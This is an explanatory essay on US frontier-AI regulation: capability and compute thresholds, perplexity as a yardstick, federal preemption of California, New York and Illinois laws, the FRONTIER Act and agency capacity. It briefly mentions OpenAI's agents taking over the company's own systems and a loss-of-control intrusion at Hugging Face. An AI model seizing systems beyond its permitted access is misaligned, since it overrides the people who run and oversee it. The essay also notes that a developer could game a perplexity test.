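Microsoft published a white paper in December that recommends legal limits on the most dangerous AI capabilities. According to Newsweek, it also recommends government evaluation of advanced models, safeguards against misuse, better incident response and international cooperation. Microsoft wants graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research, so a company would presumably have to do more as its systems did more by themselves. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that governments in 2027 "will need to define the safe frontier for AI development in law." A limit based on capability is better targeted than one based on spending, but it requires someone to measure the capability.

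The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, goes furthest. It would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. A ban would spare officials from judging models one at a time, but they would still have to decide whether a system had a forbidden trait. Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use. If the list of traits is that broad, the ban would stop far more than superintelligence. A narrower list would depend more on measurements that scientists still dispute.

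### Which measurements could trigger these powers

Computing power is the easiest trigger to check but the least informative, because it measures how much computation went into a model and shows little about what the model can do. Regulators could reasonably use it to choose which models to test, but it would be a poor reason to block one.

Evaluators can measure hacking most directly, by letting a model attack copies of real systems. A model's help with biological weapons is harder to measure because nobody can ethically run the full experiment. Researchers instead compare how well people do on related tasks with and without a model's help. When OpenAI tried this with GPT-4 and 100 participants in early 2024, it found a small improvement that it couldn't distinguish from chance. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a convincing trial still needs many people and may take longer than a 30-day review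 allows.

SB 27 depends on measuring the danger of automated research, and employees' impressions are an unreliable guide to it. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when the tools had made them 19 percent slower. Today's tools are far better and may no longer slow programmers down, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to check survey answers against timed work.

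A more general measure became the subject of a dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with developers having to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

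perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in the test, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model scores lower. The test would appeal to a regulator because it is cheap to run, it produces one number, and officials could use text they had kept secret.

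Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on December 4 and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting the next word, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its model became more dangerous. A developer could also make a model's predictions look worse during the test than they are.

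Kaplan has a stake in the question because his company would be subject to any limit, but his objections to using perplexity as the legal threshold are convincing. They matter less if regulators use perplexity only to choose which models to examine more closely. A regulator could send in testers when perplexity falls sharply, then base any order to block or suspend the model on what the testers saw it do.

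## State or federal law, and who can enforce it

Even if California passes both AB 1 and SB 27, Congress could override them. The Constitution puts valid federal law above state law, and when a federal law displaces a state one, lawyers call it preemption. Congress can specify which state laws it displaces. Courts can also infer preemption when a company can't obey both laws, or when a state law obstructs Congress's goals. A federal law could replace the state rules with stronger ones or with almost none.

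Two Supreme Court cases about California pork show how much a state law's survival can depend on Congress. In 2012 the Court struck down the state's rules on slaughtering pigs that could not walk and selling their meat, because Congress had barred states from adding to federal rules for slaughterhouses. In 2023 it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. No federal statute blocked the ban, so the producers had to argue that it interfered with interstate commerce, and they lost.

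### What a president can do alone

President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. An executive order directs federal agencies. It can't repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one, so this order works indirectly:

- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
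- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws, and the states on that list lose access to some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models change truthful answers.

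In *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025) at Latham & Watkins expected legal hurdles and called the order's full impact uncertain. An agency can preempt state law only with authority from Congress, and it is doubtful that the FCC, which regulates telephone and broadcast networks, has authority over how companies train AI models. In July 2026, the FTC nevertheless issued a draft statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which opposes preemption, replied that the FTC has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

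The funding threat is modest for a large state. California's yearly budget is more than $300 billion. Its whole allocation from the broadband program was about $1.9 billion, and the order applies only to what is left after the state has paid for building networks.

The First Amendment may be a more serious threat to laws built on disclosure. The order requires Commerce to look for state laws that unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose information. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. SB 53 requires companies to disclose their safety practices, which is closer to an ordinary product disclosure, but it also requires them to publish judgments about risk. Drafters can reduce the threat by requiring companies to disclose facts, such as test results and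 the safeguards in use.

The lawsuits so far have concerned laws other than the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination. Colorado replaced it with a lighter law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. xAI also sued California over its requirement that developers summarize their training data. Broadband Breakfast's November 29 account of the federal campaign mentions no suit against the three frontier laws.

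Colorado's retreat suggests that a lawsuit can make a state back down without a judgment, although Colorado had already been trying to rewrite its law. The order did not stop New York's governor from signing the RAISE Act eight days later, or Illinois from enacting SB 315 the following July.

### Federal proposals and promises

| Date | Federal step | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | Executive order on state AI laws | Federal agencies |
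| March 20, 2026 | White House recommendations for a law that would preempt "cumbersome" state rules | Nobody |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | Nobody |
| July 1, 2026 | FTC's proposed policy statement | Nobody |
| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a House bill with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors | Nobody unless it becomes law |
| September 29, 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Nobody in law; companies made voluntary commitments |

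The Accord comes closest to the audit duties in state law. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires any, but a month before the standards are due.

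The Accord, like the government's voluntary testing framework from June, imposes no fine on a company that backs out. Other laws might help a little. The FTC or a state could bring a deception case against a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor, and SB 53 separately forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. Neither would stop a company from openly backing out.

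### What a federal law would leave to the states

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a broad ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft Great American AI Act is narrower. For three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, but it would leave in place general laws, common-law claims and rules about how people use AI after release.

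Even that could affect a wide range of state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, AI law researcher Bullock (2026) predicts that judges would look at a law's practical effect as well as its wording, as they did in the 2012 pork case, so a state couldn't save a rule about training by presenting it as a rule about sales. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly displace a Texas law against building AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might displace laws that protect children from harmful chatbots.

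The FRONTIER Act came out of the same negotiations. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets and mentions no end date, so this narrower ban could last longer. The word "new" is also poorly chosen, because a company could argue that the bill cancels the existing state laws, while a state could argue that it only prevents additions to them.

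In November, Trahan proposed changing the bill's preemption to a floor, so that it would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The table compares the three versions. Several entries are predictions about wording that no court has interpreted.

| State measure | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | FRONTIER Act with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider incident reporting | Blocked for training and testing; unclear after release | Blocked | Allowed if more protective |
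| Compulsory audits | Mostly blocked | Blocked | Allowed if more protective |
| Ordinary negligence claims | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Strict liability for frontier developers only | Probably blocked if it targets development | Unclear | Unclear |
| Emergency orders | Blocked for training; perhaps allowed after release | Unclear | Probably allowed |
| Limits on research computing | Blocked | Unclear | Probably allowed |

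Emergency orders and research limits fall outside the FRONTIER Act's three named areas. But the bill gives the Commerce Department its own emergency power, and a company could argue that a state order interfered with that power. SB 27's monthly reporting requirement could count as a transparency rule, which would leave California with limits but make it hard to check whether companies follow them.

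A federal floor works only if someone decides which law is more protective. Federal health privacy law leaves that decision to the courts, and stricter state rules have coexisted with it for decades. Car emissions law leaves it to a federal agency, and California needs a waiver from that agency before it can enforce tougher standards. In June 2025 Congress and the president revoked several of those waivers. A federal floor for AI should therefore let state laws stand unless a court rules against them.

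The three-year bar matters most to people who expect dangerous systems soon. The forecasters who support SB 27 expect AI to surpass human researchers in 2027. If Congress passed the draft in mid-2027, states could not regulate model development until mid-2030. The draft is far from certain to pass, though. Bills that haven't become law lapse when the new Congress begins on January 3. Democrats are set to control both chambers, as Smith notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), but Trump could veto a bill that left strong state laws in place.

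### Would a national law set the standard too low?

Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in 2025 that a federal copy of SB 53 would be hard to improve because Congress is slow to amend its laws. Bullock makes a similar argument against the Great American AI Act draft. The draft takes some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53, and passing it could keep a 2026 standard in force long after AI had advanced beyond it. The draft's bar on state laws would expire, but states could not recover the time lost, and Congress could renew the bar.

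Still, Bullock regards the draft as the best federal plan for frontier AI so far, and would support it with narrower preemption and stronger enforcement. Both federal texts go well beyond SB 53:

- The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Bullock describes xAI's framework under SB 53 as bare-bones, and California has no power to demand a better one.
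- Neither federal text makes a loss of control reportable only if somebody is hurt, so the Hugging Face intrusion would probably have qualified.
- Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continues. A breach that lasted a year could cost $365 million.
- The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. After a full written finding, the limit would be 90 days, renewable on a fresh one.

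Commerce could use the emergency power only if it found a present or impending catastrophic risk. Officials might have struggled to show such a risk in July, when OpenAI's agents had so far taken over only the company's own systems.

The bill's test for an acceptable framework is also loose. The largest developers would need an outside organization to assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure major diseases could use that test to justify almost any danger. The company would get some of the benefits, while people who had no say would bear most of the risk.

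States could still help enforce a federal standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could request developers' reports and sue for the act's penalties. That would provide some protection if a federal administration lost interest in enforcement. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the system, has generally seemed skeptical of AI safety concerns.

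States would also keep their general laws under either federal text. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announces the state's case against OpenAI. The preemption clauses probably would not have blocked that case, because it cites consumer protection and nuisance law.

### What differing state rules cost

Supporters of preemption say that companies can't follow 50 sets of rules, and the executive order warns that start-ups would suffer most. That objection is weak against the three frontier laws, because their expensive duties apply only to large frontier developers. It applies better to state laws on hiring, lending or chatbots, which cover much smaller firms.

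The best-known estimate of the cost of differing state laws concerns privacy. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, estimated that 50 different state privacy laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. Privacy laws cover a huge number of firms, so this figure is a poor guide to the cost of rules for a handful of AI developers.

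Cost estimates for AI rules need the same care. In 2021 an affiliate of the same think tank claimed that Europe's AI Act would cost €31 billion over five years. It based this on a cost study by researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who replied that the affiliate had misapplied their figures, partly by ignoring work companies were already doing.

A rough calculation shows when the objection would become serious. Suppose each extra state requires five full-time staff at $500,000 each a year, including overheads, for a total of $2.5 million a year.

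| Extra states | Yearly cost | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $10 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5 million | 1% | 0.05% |
| 49 | $122.5 million | 24.5% | 1.2% |

Even the first row is probably too high for the current laws. CSIS found the same core requirements in all three, so a company can write one framework, meet the shortest reporting deadline and send similar documents to each state. Beyond those, the laws mostly add paperwork, such as New York's ownership filing, though Illinois also requires an audit.

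The industry has partly accepted this arrangement. OpenAI told an Illinois committee that aligned laws in California, New York and Illinois could set a national direction (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. They were promoting their own bill, but even if the true figure were half that, a developer could hardly give up those markets.

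The cost argument will get stronger if states stop copying one another's laws. AB 1 would lower the computing threshold, and SB 27 has no counterpart in New York or Illinois. SB 27 could also restrict how a company uses data centers in Texas or Virginia, which invites a constitutional challenge over interstate commerce. California would have a better defense if it tied the limits closely to companies' activities in the state.

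### Whether the agencies can do the work

None of the three state laws sets a minimum number of AI specialists or a fixed budget for them. The three agencies also start with different experience, funding and powers.

| | Relevant experience | How it pays for AI work | Power to write rules under the AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | A warning center staffed day and night, and the state's cybersecurity center | State budget; no fee on developers | Very narrow |
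| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Cyberattack reports from banks and insurers on a 72-hour deadline since 2017 | Charges on large developers | Broad |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency | Radiation monitoring around 11 nuclear reactors | Charges on large developers | None stated |

New York seems best placed to build a specialist team. Its financial regulator has roughly 1,400 employees and had built a cryptocurrency unit of about 60 people by 2023. But the new AI office has little power to punish developers itself. It can fine them $1,000 a day for a missing or false ownership filing, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but must leave larger penalties to the attorney general.

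Cal OES's current workload is small. If five large developers sent quarterly summaries of internal risk, the office would receive 20 documents a year, which a few capable people could read closely. Under AB 1, it would have far more work, including handling one-hour reports at night, supervising evaluators inside companies, and deciding within a day whether to suspend a model. SB 27 would add quarterly decisions about research computing.

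An office that hired 20 specialists at $300,000 each and spent another $4 million on computing would cost $10 million a year, or $2 million for each of five developers. That is 0.4 percent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. California could easily collect this money, but SB 53 doesn't authorize a fee, so the office has to compete for funding with wildfire and earthquake response.

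Pay may be a harder problem. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. No state will match that, but an agency can still recruit people who want public work, borrow academics for a year or two, and hire outside evaluators for the most technical tests.

The federal government has clear advantages over the states. Bullock argues that no state can match its experience with complicated regulation, and that such expertise can't be built in the middle of a crisis. The federal government also controls secret information about nuclear and biological weapons, which evaluators may need to judge whether a model's answers are dangerous. A state office would usually have to rely on someone else's conclusion.

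But the federal government doesn't have enough capacity yet either. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, proposes $100 million a year for the federal testing center, CAISI, from 2027 to 2029. The center's predecessor received $10 million in 2024. The draft would also let the center charge fees and pay experts more than the ordinary federal maximum of just under $200,000. If teams used computing at the rate METR did during its OpenAI investigation, $100 million would cover the computing for six of them for a year, with nothing left for salaries. The draft would only authorize the money, and Congress would have to provide it in a separate vote.

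### Which developers escape the thresholds

A threshold of 10^26 operations is easier to understand through a common approximation for language models:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The tokens are those in the training data. For a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, the formula counts the active ones. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

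6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek trained its model with about one-thirtieth of the computing set as the American threshold, yet the model came close to the leading American ones of its day. DeepSeek could have released it in California without any duty under a law like SB 53. A developer can also train a small model on a larger model's answers. The laws count later training of the same model, but they don't clearly count the computing used to train the larger model.

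The revenue test has a different gap, since it misses well-funded companies with little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, an AI lab, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If a company like that trained a frontier model, California's SB 53 would require it to report incidents but not to have a safety framework, and the company could not be fined under the law. The test also counts only the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company whose revenue grew tenfold in February could stay outside the large developer category until the following January.

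AB 1 would close much of this gap by counting research spending instead. The FRONTIER Act counts spending too, but its large category requires at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years and revenue above $50 million. A laboratory with no sales would fall outside that category, however much it spent. Developers would have to hire an outside organization for continuing risk assessments only once they reached $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue.

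California's procedure for revising its definitions is slow. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes by January 1, 2027, and every year after. The department must consider federal and international thresholds, and whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it. It should also favor tests that outsiders can verify. The legislature must then pass a bill, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028.

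By then the threshold will be just over four years old. If training efficiency doubles every 16 months, as Reason Foundation estimates, a developer in January 2028 could match a late-2023 model of 10^26 operations with about a ninth as many:

10^26 ÷ 2^(50/16) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

This is close to the 10^25 that AB 1 proposes, so the bill would roughly restore the original coverage without greatly expanding it. The lower number would go out of date in the same way. A state could keep it as the usual test and let an agency add a smaller model if an evaluation finds a listed dangerous ability, much as European officials can.

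The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds for computing, revenue and spending by regulation, which would remove some companies from the law's coverage, but its summary mentions no power to lower them. Without that power, if a more efficient training method made dangerous models possible at 10^24 operations, officials would have to wait for Congress to lower the computing threshold.
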